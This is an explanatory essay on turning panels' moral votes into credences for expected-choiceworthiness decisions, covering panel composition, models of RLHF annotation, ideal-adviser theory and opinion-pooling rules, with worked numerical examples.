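# Aggregating Moral Judgements into Credences: Whose Votes Count, and How Much

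## How moral votes can set credences

Aggregating moral judgements into credences means asking many people a moral question and using their answers to set a credence in each of the rival moral views. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 (complete disbelief) and 1 (certainty). The procedure belongs partly to ethics and partly to social epistemology, the study of how people form knowledge and belief together. It appeals to people who have to act while moral views conflict and don't want to rely on private conviction alone. Much of the explicit work on it comes from machine ethics, the field that tries to give automated systems some capacity for moral decisions, but a hospital committee could use the same arithmetic. The resulting credences depend on who answers and how much each answer counts, and in close cases changing either can reverse a decision.

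### Moral uncertainty and expected choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about ordinary facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows all the relevant ordinary facts, she may not know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

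People already know roughly how to act under factual uncertainty. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a 1-in-1000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years, and a device costing a million dollars that would deflect it. Building the device is obviously right, even though the money will almost certainly be wasted. Similarly, a moral view that is probably false can still deserve weight in a decision if ignoring it would be very bad were it true. On this reasoning, someone who thinks there is only some chance that killing animals for food is wrong might have grounds to stop eating meat.

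Expected choiceworthiness turns the thought into a sum. Choiceworthiness is the term MacAskill and his co-authors use for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. For each moral view, take the value the option has if that view is right, multiply it by the credence in that view, and add up the results:

$$EC(a) = \sum_i C(T_i)\,CW_i(a)$$

Here $a$ is the option, $T_i$ is one of the moral views, $C(T_i)$ is the credence in it, and $CW_i(a)$ is the option's value under it. The credences sum to 1. MacAskill and colleagues defend choosing the option with the highest total as the default rule, with departures for cases where the expectation is not well defined. The forum introduction *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* describes a simpler alternative, "My Favourite Theory", which is to act on whichever view seems best and ignore the rest. Using that rule requires knowing only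 which credence is largest, whereas calculating the total requires a number for each credence.

Sepielli observes that few people object to an 83% chance that a candidate will win an election, but many would be suspicious of a 35% chance that utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall) is true. Reading the 35% as a frequency seems hopeless, since basic moral claims are timeless and there is no run of trials in which utilitarianism comes out true 35 times in 100. He says the easiest solution is to treat the number as somebody's level of confidence, because people plainly do have intermediate levels of confidence in moral claims. But he does not think this is quite enough, because a Nazi's great confidence in his own moral outlook does nothing to excuse him. What seems to matter is how well grounded the confidence is.

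The sum makes a second demand: the values have to be on a common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, put the difficulty in terms of units. If one theory's values come in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight simply because its numbers are bigger. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out a four-step procedure for such cases, which they take from the philosopher Kyle Bogosian and from MacAskill's work:

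1. Merge the theories whose values are already comparable into a single theory, averaging their values by credence.
2. For a theory that only ranks the options, score each option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it.
3. Divide each theory's values by their standard deviation, so that large numbers bring no extra pull.
4. Take the credence-weighted sum.

The third step can make the outcome depend entirely on the credences. Takeshita and colleagues report that Bogosian wanted the standard deviation to be calculated over a broad, representative set of actions, so that a choice that is trivial according to a theory stays trivial. They found such a set hard to select and used only the available options. When there are only two, dividing by the standard deviation gives every theory that prefers one to the other the same gap between them, whatever the original stakes.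 The option whose supporting theories hold more than half of the credence then wins.

### Asking a panel

The formula does not supply its own credences. Apart from a short argument that people ought to be reasonably unsure of their moral views, MacAskill and colleagues do not discuss what credence anyone should have in a given theory. A decision-maker could use their own credences or ask a panel of judges, meaning people whose moral judgements count towards the result. The underlying worry is old. Catholic theologians, including Bartolomé de Medina in the sixteenth century and Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth, long debated what to do when the Church Fathers disagreed on a moral matter.

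In machine ethics, the idea owes much to Bogosian's *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017). He argued that projects to build moral reasoning into machines had failed to deal satisfactorily with the disagreement between approaches to moral philosophy, and that designers should respond by making machines that are fundamentally uncertain about morality. He also described a computational framework for doing so. Takeshita and colleagues report that he suggested several methods for setting the credences, one of which is to use the rate at which philosophers endorse each theory. Under this method, the philosophers are a panel of judges, and each theory's share of their endorsements becomes its credence.

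Takeshita and colleagues more or less used that method. In the PhilPapers Survey, a poll of philosophers, consequentialism (the family of views, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results) had 32% support, deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) had 31% and virtue ethics (which looks to good character) had 37%. The team treated these figures as roughly equal and gave all three theories the same weight. The rounding makes little difference to most decisions, but virtue ethics had about a fifth more support than deontology, and that gap could change the result of a close decision. The team took the values in their sum from language models that they had trained on the judgements of non-specialist crowdworkers. The output therefore combined the views of two quite different groups, philosophers for the credences and crowdworkers for the values.

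Other proposals include the views of people who aren't philosophers. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the credences come from the system designer's beliefs or from "a survey of relevant stakeholders", and they suggest thinking of a credence as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours the theory. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, use real people as the electorate. Participants choose between policies in an experiment, without having to name a moral theory, and a statistical model (a latent class choice model) sorts the choices into a small number of classes with distinct moral preferences. The model estimates how large each class is and how much value its members put on each policy. The class sizes serve as credences and the class values as choiceworthiness.

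To derive credences from moral votes, Martinho and colleagues redefine credence as the share of the population that adheres to a theory, or equivalently the probability that a randomly sampled person adheres to it. They regard this as congruent with Bogosian's definition, which they quote, of credence as an "assignment of probabilities to various moral theories of being correct". The two quantities obey the same arithmetic, but they measure different things. If nine in ten people in a society approve of slavery, the probability that a randomly sampled person approves of it is 0.9, but it does not follow that slavery is 90% likely to be permissible. Inferring the second probability from the first requires a further argument, unless the votes were never meant to track correctness.

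Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, also treat credences as a proxy for proportions: if half of a population prefers a deontological evaluation and half a consequentialist one, each gets 0.5. They object that people usually answer questions about generic scenarios, whereas a machine acts in a particular one. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, which can save either an unconscious patient or a scarce stock of insulin. The robot cannot reliably forecast how long the blockade will last, so they apply a factor of 0.1 that lowers the credence in the utilitarian evaluation of saving the insulin. The caution is sensible, but a bad forecast is a gap in factual knowledge, so the doubt seems to belong in the estimate of how many lives the insulin would save. The credence in utilitarianism could stay at 0.5, because the judges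 who produced that figure were voting on a moral view and not on the robot's forecasting.

Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge discuss an objection to Bogosian's article in *Minds and Machines Special Edition Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, their introduction to the journal issue that carried it. The worry is that people who disagree about morality will also disagree about the credences, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on without end. By their account, Bogosian admitted that there would be some errors but replied that there was no alternative. They answer that keeping a human in the loop is a familiar alternative. But a human overseer who decides case by case, without writing down a credence, still has to weigh the views against each other, and other people will dispute the weighing.

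The editors' second doubt is that a procedure for choosing between moral theories may be political rather than moral, a way to judge between the claims of the people who advocate them. This matters for panels because a fair way of sharing influence among citizens is not necessarily a good way to find out which view is right.

### A panel of one hundred

A small example shows how much the result can depend on who votes. Suppose 70% of a population belongs to group A, 20% to B and 10% to C. A call for volunteers produces a panel of 100 judges, with 85 from A, 10 from B and 5 from C. Everyone favours one of two moral views, V or W. In group A 60% favour V, in B 40% do and in C 20% do. The volunteers from each group divide in the same proportions as the whole group.

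| Group | Share of population | Judges on the panel | Fraction favouring V | Votes for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 85 | 60% | 51 |
| B | 20% | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| C | 10% | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Total | 100% | 100 | | 56 |

The decision concerns a policy that is worth +10 if V is right and −10 if W is right, on a scale the two views share. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both. With $c$ as the credence in V, and $1-c$ as the credence in W, the expected choiceworthiness of the policy is

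$$10c - 10(1-c) = 20c - 10$$

The raw vote share for V, counting every judge once, is 56 out of 100, or 0.56. If the decision-maker uses that share as the credence in V, the policy is worth 20 × 0.56 − 10 = +1.2, and the decision-maker should adopt it. At $c = 0.5$ the policy is worth 0, and at any lower credence doing nothing is better.

Changing the panel's composition, meaning the share of judges from each group, can change the credence even if everyone's opinions stay the same. If 20 of group A's seats go to group C, the panel has 65 judges from A, 10 from B and 25 from C. The votes for V are then 39 + 4 + 5 = 48, so the credence falls to 0.48, the policy is worth −0.4, and the decision-maker should reject it.

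The dependence is easy to write down in general. Let $b$ and $g$ be the fractions of the panel that come from B and C. Then the vote share for V is $0.6 - 0.2b - 0.4g$, and the policy is worth

$$2 - 4b - 8g$$

Giving one of A's seats to C therefore hurts the policy twice as much as giving it to B. For the volunteer panel, $b = 0.1$ and $g = 0.05$, so the result is again +1.2.

The choice of panel can reverse the decision only if the break-even credence falls within the range of possible vote shares, which runs from 0.2 (everyone from C) to 0.6 (everyone from A). If the policy were worth −15 under W instead of −10, the break-even credence would be 15/25, or 0.6, and no panel drawn from these groups could exceed it. If the policy were worth only −2 under W, the break-even credence would be about 0.17, and even a panel made up entirely of group C would favour the policy. Composition therefore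 matters only when the groups disagree and the stakes on the two sides are of similar size, which is often true of contested public questions.

### Admission, weights and pooling

Turning a population's moral judgements into a credence requires three separate choices: who may vote, how much each vote counts, and what formula converts the weighted votes into a credence. People who argue about "representative" panels often conflate these choices. Using philosophers' endorsement rates as credences, for example, means that only philosophers vote, their votes count equally, and the credence in a view equals the share of them who endorse it. A critic who dislikes the result could object to any one of these choices and accept the other two.

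Admission determines who the judges are. The example used an open call, which brought in too many people from A and too few from B and C relative to the population. A lottery or a test of competence would have selected a different hundred people.

Weighting takes the judges as given and sets how much each one's vote counts. It can produce the same vote share as a change in who is admitted. Suppose we keep the original volunteers but weight their votes so that A carries 65% of the total, B 10% and C 25%. The vote share for V is again 0.48, as it was when group C had 25 seats. But the weighted result is much less stable, because group C has only five judges, each carrying 5% of the total weight. If one of the four who favour W switches to V, the share rises to 0.53 and the policy passes. On the panel with 25 judges from C, one such switch raises the share only to 0.49 and the policy still fails.

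The pooling rule, the formula that turns many judgements into one credence, comes last. The example has so far used the simplest rule, which sets the credence equal to the vote share. Other rules treat each vote as evidence and can give a credence far from 0.56 on the same ballots. A crude rule that gives the majority's view a credence of 1 would make the policy worth +10 on the volunteer panel, the same value as if the 44 judges who favoured W had not voted.

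## What the votes are supposed to show

Whether 0.56 or 1 is the better credence on those ballots depends on what the 100 judges were doing when they voted. They might have been giving evidence about which moral view is true, or about what their community believes, rightly or wrongly. Or they might have been exercising a right to settle the question, in which case a decision-maker has reason to respect their choice even if she thinks it mistaken. An organiser needs to decide which reading applies before saying who belongs on the panel or what to do with a 56–44 split.

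### Extension, evidence and authority

Work on training AI systems offers a useful account of the options. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare a language model's outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train the model towards the kind of output people preferred. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why developers should take notice of the annotators and distinguishes three models of what they contribute.

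On the extension model, annotators stand in for the developers, who don't have time to judge every case. A good annotator answers as the developers would, and they have no reason to defer to her when they disagree. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A moral panel recruited this way would reproduce the organiser's own opinions with some noise, so it would not help anyone who wants to look beyond their own convictions.

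The evidence model gives annotators independent weight because they know something the developers don't, so it would be irrational to ignore them. They may know a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, or what a community believes, such as whether its members find a word offensive. The first two readings of a moral vote are both versions of this model.

If the annotators' judgements have authority, they count because of who the annotators are, and they give developers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything. Coyne thinks a lone annotator is unlikely to have this authority. He suggests that a group might have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the organisation running the exercise agrees to be bound by their judgements. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature", and draws on philosophers who would choose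 real legislators by lot. Since the public neither elected the group nor agreed to obey it, its authority depends almost entirely on how the organisers selected it. The volunteer panel in the earlier example lacks this authority because its members chose themselves and group A was over-represented.

The models lead to different panels and different ways of handling the answers:

| Reading of the vote | Whom to ask | What disagreement among judges suggests | What to pass on |
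|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the organiser's view | People likely to answer as the organiser would | Error | Usually the majority answer |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Error by somebody | Usually the majority answer |
| Evidence about a community's beliefs | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Real variety of opinion | The percentages |
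| Authority | A random or representative sample | A conflict that needs a fair settlement | Whatever fairness requires, with majority rule as a starting point |

The advice on facts needs changing when the goal is a credence. Coyne defends passing on the majority answer by citing the jury theorem, which describes when majorities are more reliable than their members. The majority answer may be good enough for a developer who needs a yes or a no to train on. But a decision-maker calculating expected choiceworthiness needs to know how strong the evidence is, and neither the majority answer nor the percentages alone show this.

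The wording of the question also affects what the votes show. "Given what you know, is this true?" asks for evidence about a fact, "Would most people find this offensive?" asks about the community, and "Should the system be able to produce this?" asks the annotator to decide. Coyne complains that many instructions in RLHF research fit several models of annotation at once, so some annotators may be guessing at company policy while others report their own convictions. He suggests this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Moral surveys can have the same problem. If half the judges say what they personally think and the other half say what they take their society to think, the 56% is not a good estimate of either the judges' views or their society's.

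An organiser can sometimes combine two models. The most promising pair is evidence and authority. Coyne cites the political philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries track the truth and because they are randomly selected. Extension and authority can't be combined, because an organiser who removes judges for disagreeing with her can't then present the views of those who remain as the public's.

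### Diverse panels and representative panels

Coyne treats diversity and representation as slightly different ideals, though people who want broader panels often ask for both together. A panel is diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its make-up roughly matches the population's. In the running example, a representative panel would have about 70, 20 and 10 judges from groups A, B and C. A panel of 40, 30 and 30 would include much more of the range of opinion within B and C, but it would represent the population poorly.

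Whether an organiser should want a representative panel or a diverse one depends on what the votes are for. If they are evidence about the community's beliefs, the panel should be representative, for the same reason an opinion poll should be. If they are evidence about a fact, such as how much harm a policy would do, Coyne thinks diversity is more important. He appeals to standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they are able to know, and infers that outsiders will often fail to anticipate harms that people in the affected position can see. On the authority model, representation matters most, although there may be a case for giving very small groups more influence than their numbers would give them. On the extension model, neither ideal applies.

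The argument from standpoint seems to give a stronger reason to hear from people than to count their votes. A patient who explains how a policy would hurt her gives everyone else new information. If she only ticks the box for W, hers is one vote in a hundred, and nobody can tell whether she cast it because she noticed a harm or out of habit.

### What the votes measure if there are moral facts

Coyne says choosing between the models is "effectively a metaethical question". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. He recommends the evidence model where some standard settles the matter, whether that standard is independent of opinion or made up of a community's values. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, he thinks the votes aren't evidence of anything, which leaves the extension or authority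 model.

Whether to use the authority model doesn't depend only on metaethics, though. Coyne considers whether a language model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the result is an objective fact but still recommends the authority model, because refusing raises questions about democratic legitimacy.

If moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, just as the facts of chemistry don't, then all 100 judges could be wrong. Their votes would be evidence about the moral facts only if people's moral opinions tend to respond to those facts.

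Relativism, in its simplest form, makes the facts much easier to find. If "V is right for us" just means that most of us accept V, a poll measures almost exactly the right thing. But the resulting credence still isn't the vote share. Suppose the 100 judges were a random sample from a large population, and the decision-maker began by treating every share of support for V, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. A count of 56 out of 100 would then make it about 88% likely that most of the population favours V. A count of 560 out of 1,000 would raise that to above 99.9%, because a larger sample with the same vote share is much better evidence about the population.

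On a third family of views, what people would prefer under ideal conditions makes the moral facts what they are. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, examines accounts on which the people whose preferences count, the advisers, are actual people idealised to be rational, well informed and impartial. The advisers may be everyone, which makes the moral facts the same for all, or the members of one society, which gives a more demanding kind of relativism.

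This gives Adler a reason for equality. If the advisers' preferences constitute the facts, every adviser counts the same. If they were only evidence of facts that held on other grounds, some advisers might have special expertise, and equal weight would be unwarranted. But this equality holds between idealised people, so it doesn't commit an ideal-adviser theorist to counting ordinary votes equally. An actual judge's vote is only evidence of what she and others would prefer if they were better informed and less partial, and some votes are better evidence of this than others. For example, if a judge has misunderstood what the policy does, her vote is poor evidence even of her own idealised preference.

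Idealisation may not bring agreement either. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would converge, because a justification for a desire must be one that other people could also see as a justification. Adler replies that the concept of rationality doesn't clearly demand convergence. He imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own place in society and prefers much higher income taxes for the sake of equality, even at a substantial cost to overall well-being, because equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. Someone raised differently could be just as informed, coherent and impartial and prefer the opposite. Adler thinks people can reasonably accept or reject convergence.

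If the advisers can disagree, something has to turn their rankings into moral facts. In the background is a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow: as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts, no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a certain short list of conditions. Adler relaxes one of them by letting the combined ranking have gaps, so that two options can be noncomparable, with neither better than the other and the two not equally good. He then assumes:

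- if every adviser strictly prefers one option to another, it is morally better;
- if every adviser thinks one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good;
- every adviser has equal weight;
- the comparison between two options depends only on how the advisers rank those two;
- the advisers might have any combination of rankings.

With more than two options, he proves, exactly one rule meets all these conditions. He calls it the Unanimity Rule:

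$$x \succeq_M y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x \succeq_k y \text{ for every adviser } k$$

Here $x \succeq_M y$ means that $x$ is morally at least as good as $y$, and $x \succeq_k y$ means that adviser $k$ thinks so. If one adviser strictly prefers $x$ and another strictly prefers $y$, the options are noncomparable, however many people support each option.

Majority rule can still be used if the possible disagreements are limited, for example when the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each adviser likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. But Adler finds it plausible that the same pattern of rankings should give the same moral verdict whatever the options are. If that is right, and if advisers could rank the options in any way in enough situations, the Unanimity Rule applies wherever there are more than two options. Adler concedes that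 this may produce too much noncomparability, and that it could be a reason to give up the condition about comparing options two at a time.

Suppose the idealised advisers themselves split 56–44 between adopting the policy in the running example and doing nothing. If majority rule determines which option is better, the policy is better, and anyone who knew of the split should be certain of it. If the Unanimity Rule determines this, neither option is better, and the credence that the policy is better should be 0. So 0.56 is the wrong credence under either rule. The expected choiceworthiness calculation also leaves out the possibility that neither option is better, because it values the policy at either +10 or −10. Adler's theorem permits majority rule when there are only two options, but it would be strange if offering a half-sized version of the policy made the full policy and doing nothing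 noncomparable.

### When 56% can become 0.56

"56% of the panel favour V" fairly reports the panel's opinion. Concluding that V is 56% likely to be true requires assuming that there is a truth about V and W, and that judges are more likely to vote for a view if it is true. It also requires assumptions about how much more likely they are to do so, how far they share each other's mistakes, and how plausible each view was before the vote. If people would have voted the same way whichever view was true, the votes should not change the credence. But if judges are even slightly reliable and reach their opinions separately, a lead of twelve votes can justify a credence well above 0.56.

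Some premises give V a probability of exactly 0.56. Suppose the decision-maker knows that one of the 100 judges is infallible about morality and thinks each equally likely to be that judge. Then the probability that V is true is the probability that the infallible judge is among the 56 who voted for it. But nobody believes this assumption about a real panel. It also oddly implies that 5,600 votes out of 10,000 would support V no more strongly than 56 out of 100.

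Someone could defend the vote share as a fair division of influence instead of a probability, which is closer to the authority reading. But then it is unclear why the shares should go into a formula for expected choiceworthiness. Szabo and Modgil call an outcome "fanatical" when a theory with low credence, or with very few advocates in a society, has an outsized effect on it, but these are two different complaints. Suppose 95% of the panel favour V, on which the policy is worth +10, and 5% favour W. The policy fails if its value on W is below −190. If the 5% is a probability, rejecting the policy may be ordinary caution, like paying for a device to deflect an asteroid that will probably never come. But if it is a share of the citizens, one person in twenty has overruled the other nineteen because their theory uses larger numbers. A decision-maker who wants to divide influence fairly needs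 an argument for giving people more of it when their theory assigns higher stakes.

Aggregating people's opinions still requires moral judgement. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that replacing explicit moral theory with collective preferences only moves the moral commitments elsewhere. Choosing who has standing and which procedure to use is itself a moral decision, and it may be harder to see in a technical design than in a stated theory.

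### Should anyone defer to a moral vote?

Many people think there is something wrong with taking moral beliefs on trust. If a chemist says that a liquid is poisonous, it is sensible to believe her without following the chemistry. But suppose someone gives up meat only because 56 out of 100 strangers told her that eating it was wrong. Her belief may be true, but she can't say what is wrong with eating meat, and she won't know what to think about a slightly different case. On this objection, people should work out and understand their own moral views, and a poll can't do that for them. A related worry is that nobody can check a moral adviser's record as they could check a chemist's, so it is hard to know whom to trust.

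For an individual, part of the answer is that changing a credence is a smaller step than adopting a belief. Learning that many thoughtful people disagree can reasonably make someone less sure, even if she still reasons for herself. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, note that theorists of moral uncertainty treat widespread disagreement as a key reason to be uncertain.

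A third party who sets policy for other people is in a different position, because improving their own moral understanding is not their main aim. When a hospital committee decides who gets a scarce treatment, patients and staff with many different convictions have to live with the result. If the committee acts only on its chair's moral view, everyone else ends up deferring to the chair. Consulting a panel at least spreads the influence more widely, and the committee can use the votes without any of its members adopting the majority's view.

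This reply seems to separate two problems that the objection treats as one, but it solves only one. It explains why a policymaker may give weight to other people's views without failing as a moral agent, but it does not show that the votes are accurate. If moral testimony is poor evidence for an individual, it is also poor evidence for a committee, which would then have to defend its use of the panel on grounds of fairness or legitimacy.

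The committee also remains responsible for what it does. Coyne warns against developers who claim that their annotators are independent experts or public representatives while keeping real control. This makes the annotators appear responsible for any harm, although the developers retain most of the responsibility. A committee could be criticised for the same reason if it picked a convenient panel and then said that the public had decided.

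### Weight apart from truth

Barrett and Schmidt describe how citizens' views could matter both as evidence and for other reasons. They start from the public justification principle, under which a government may enforce a law only if the law can be justified to all reasonable people. Political philosophers usually defend this principle by appealing to values such as respect. Barrett and Schmidt ask whether a government that is unsure which moral theory is right should follow the principle anyway.

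A simple argument for public justification is that if at least one reasonable person is right about every law, then a law that no reasonable person rejects must be safe to enforce. But this leaves out the risk of failing to enforce a law that should be enforced, and how much is at stake on each side. Barrett and Schmidt add that when a reasonable person objects to a law, there is a significant chance that she is right. Even if she is wrong, enforcing the law against her may be disrespectful, or may damage social trust and stability. Some moral theories count these as reasons against enforcement and others don't, but no plausible theory treats public justification as bad in itself, so they argue that an uncertain government should give it some positive value. For a similar reason, they hold that there is at least a weak presumption against coercion. They also note that the test need not be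 hard to pass, because a law can be justified to someone who thinks it far from ideal but better than no law at all.

Barrett and Schmidt themselves offer a tax on meat as a counterexample to a strict rule against laws that some reasonable people reject. The rule would block the tax because some reasonable people think animals have no moral status and would therefore reject it. But humans kill more than 100 billion animals a year in factory farms, and Barrett and Schmidt argue that even someone with a credence of 0.05 that this is wrong should find it disastrous in expectation. They conclude that public justification is a weighty consideration that very high stakes can override, and they favour giving it more weight when more people object or the objections are stronger.

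In the running example, the reason to respect people who object should affect the value of the policy but not the credence in V. At a credence of 0.56, the policy was worth +1.2. Suppose the decision-maker also has a credence of 0.3 that imposing it on the 44% who object would wrong them, and that such a wrong would be worth −5 on the same scale. That subtracts 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the policy is now worth −0.3 and she should reject it, even though her credence in V is still 0.56. If she had lowered that credence instead, she would have been treating a reason to respect the objectors as evidence that they were right.

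The two kinds of weight can also belong to different people. Barrett and Schmidt think outsiders' objections to a country's laws deserve some weight, since anyone who might be right is relevant. Insiders' objections deserve more, partly because insiders may know more about local conditions and partly because the state coerces them. Barrett and Schmidt leave open whether treating a whole society as having credences means aggregating the beliefs of everyone, of all reasonable people, or only of the parties to the decision.

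Their preferred version of the principle also depends on how strongly the judges object, which a simple ballot doesn't record. The 44 judges who favour W may regard the policy as a small mistake or as a disaster they could not live with. The vote share is 0.56 in both cases, but the reason not to impose the policy is much stronger in the second.

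## Rules for turning votes into credences

A ballot that offers only V and W doesn't record how confident a judge is. Someone who is nearly certain of V and someone who barely prefers it each add one vote. An organiser can ask the judges for their credences instead, but then needs a rule for combining them, and the standard rules can give results different enough to reverse a decision.

### Averaging

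The vote share is an average. Write 1 for each judge who favours V and 0 for each who favours W, multiply by the judges' weights, and add up. Linear pooling does the same with the judges' own credences:

$$c(V) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(V)$$

Here $c_i(V)$ is judge $i$'s credence in V and $w_i$ is her weight, with the weights summing to 1. If three equally weighted judges have credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled credence is 1.9/3, or 0.63. If they voted instead, V's share would be 2/3, or 0.67, because each vote counts as a credence of 1 or 0.

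Averaging is simple, and a theorem also supports it. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the theorem to work from the early 1980s. When there are more than two possibilities, linear pooling is the only kind of rule that meets two conditions. The first is that the pooled credence in any claim depends only on the judges' credences in that claim. The second is that if all the judges have exactly the same credences, the panel has them too. The first condition is useful in practice because it stops an organiser from changing the panel's credence in one claim by adding or removing others from the list.

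The theorem also limits how voters can be weighted. Dietrich and List point out that weights that vary from claim to claim can produce credences that break the laws of probability. This can happen even when the variation seems sensible, such as giving a doctor more weight on whether a patient suffers and a philosopher more weight on what suffering matters for.

Averaging can also link claims that every judge considers independent. Suppose one judge has a credence of 0.9 that animals matter morally and 0.9 that future people do, and a second judge has 0.1 in each. Both treat the claims as independent, so their credences that both are true are 0.81 and 0.01. Averaging gives 0.5 for each claim and 0.41 for both together, but if the claims were independent, the credence in both would be 0.25. This may be less of a fault than it looks, because a decision-maker who doesn't know which judge to trust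 could reasonably take the truth of one claim as a sign that the first judge is right about the other. Dietrich and List also doubt that a rule should always preserve independence, and the main alternatives to averaging don't preserve it either.

Their more serious complaint is that averaging doesn't properly combine the information behind the judges' opinions. They conclude that linear pooling is well justified procedurally, as a fair representation of what the judges think, but not epistemically, even when more competent judges get more weight.

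### Multiplying

Logarithmic pooling, which Dietrich and List call geometric pooling, multiplies the credences instead of adding them. Each judge's credence is raised to the power of her weight, and a final division makes the results sum to 1:

$$c(V) = \frac{\prod_i c_i(V)^{w_i}}{\prod_i c_i(V)^{w_i} + \prod_i c_i(W)^{w_i}}$$

The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the credence in V divided by the credence in W. The three judges' odds are 9, 9 and 1/9. Their product is 9, and its cube root gives combined odds of 2.08, or a credence of 0.68 in V.

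That is close to the 0.63 from averaging, but the rules can diverge when a judge is very confident. If the third judge's credence in V drops from 0.1 to 0.001, linear pooling gives 0.60 and logarithmic pooling gives 0.30. The policy in the running example would then be worth +2 under the first rule and −4 under the second. Under logarithmic pooling, a judge whose credence in V is 0 has a veto, since anything multiplied by 0 is 0. Logarithmic pooling therefore can't work on simple ballots read as certainties, because the V voters and W voters would veto each other's view and the formula would divide by zero.

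Despite this drawback, logarithmic pooling gives the same credence whether the panel updates on a new argument before or after pooling. Suppose the three original judges hear an argument that they all take to triple the odds on V. Under logarithmic pooling, the credence rises from 0.68 to 0.86 in either order. Under linear pooling, it is 0.84 if the organiser pools first and 0.73 if the judges update first. It seems wrong for the panel's final view to depend on this order.

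Dietrich and List think logarithmic pooling suits judges who have all relied on the same information. If each judge has information of her own, they recommend multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the odds without taking a root. Two judges who both started at 0.5 and reached 0.9 on separate evidence together support a credence of 0.99. So the condition that a unanimous panel should keep its judges' credences isn't always right. Moral judges probably fall between these two cases. They have mostly heard the same famous arguments, but some also know from experience what it is like to be poor or to care for a dying parent.

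Researchers still disagree about whether averaging can be defended as a way of learning from other people. *Support for geometric pooling* (2020) describes an impossibility result for judges with a common prior, meaning the same credences before seeing any evidence. Outside trivial cases, an average that gives every judge some weight can't match what a Bayesian (someone who revises credences by the laws of probability) would conclude from their opinions. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, nevertheless represents averaging as a Bayesian update on other people's opinions. Under certain modelling assumptions, he can equate a judge's weight with her truth-conduciveness, a notion from work on the jury theorem. The two results rest on different assumptions, and a defender of averaging has to say which ones fit moral judges.

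Elkin and Pettigrew say in *Opinion Pooling* that no single strategy works for every occasion. One option they survey is to use a range of credences instead of a single number. If one person's credence is 0.2 and another's is 0.4, the group's opinion might be the whole interval between them. For the three judges, that interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the policy's value ranges from −8 to +8. This represents the disagreement accurately, but a decision-maker still needs a way to choose.

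### Updating on the votes

A decision-maker can also treat each vote as evidence, like a witness's statement. Hart (2017), in *Attitude Aggregation for Democratically Structured Groups*, bases an account of group opinion on this idea. He imagines a "Steward", a rational agent whose only evidence is the honest testimony of the group's members, and identifies the opinion of a group of equals with what the Steward could rationally believe.

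To calculate a credence in this way, the decision-maker needs a prior, meaning her credence before she sees the votes, and an estimate of how reliable the judges are. Suppose each judge votes for the true view with probability $p$, independently of the others, whichever view is true. Each vote for V then multiplies the odds on V by $p/(1-p)$, and each vote for W divides them by the same amount. After $m$ votes for V and $n$ for W,

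$$\frac{c(V)}{c(W)} = \frac{c_0(V)}{c_0(W)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m-n}$$

where $c_0$ is the prior. In the running example the vote is 56 to 44. With an even prior and $p = 0.55$, the odds are $(0.55/0.45)^{12}$, or about 11 to 1, and the credence in V is about 0.92. This makes the policy worth +8.3, compared with +1.2 when the credence was the vote share.

The two numbers answer different questions. The vote share describes the panel, while the 0.92 is the probability that V is true, given the votes, the prior and the assumed accuracy. Someone who knows only the ballots can't calculate that probability, which changes quickly with the assumed accuracy:

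| Chance that each judge is right | Credence in V after a 56–44 vote |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 |

The decision-maker probably doesn't know which row describes the judges. If she thinks they are equally likely to be 55% or 50% accurate, her credence in V is 0.72. If she thinks they are equally likely to be 55% or 45% accurate, the vote is not evidence for or against V, and her credence stays at 0.5.

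Once the judges' accuracy is fixed, only the size of the lead matters, so 12 votes to 0 and 56 to 44 support V equally strongly. With 560 votes to 440, the vote share is still 0.56, but the calculated chance that V is false is less than one in ten billion. Nobody should be that sure of a contested moral view because of a survey, and the most likely error is the assumption that all 1,000 judges err independently. Real judges share upbringings and arguments, and they also differ in accuracy, so the 0.92 only illustrates the method.

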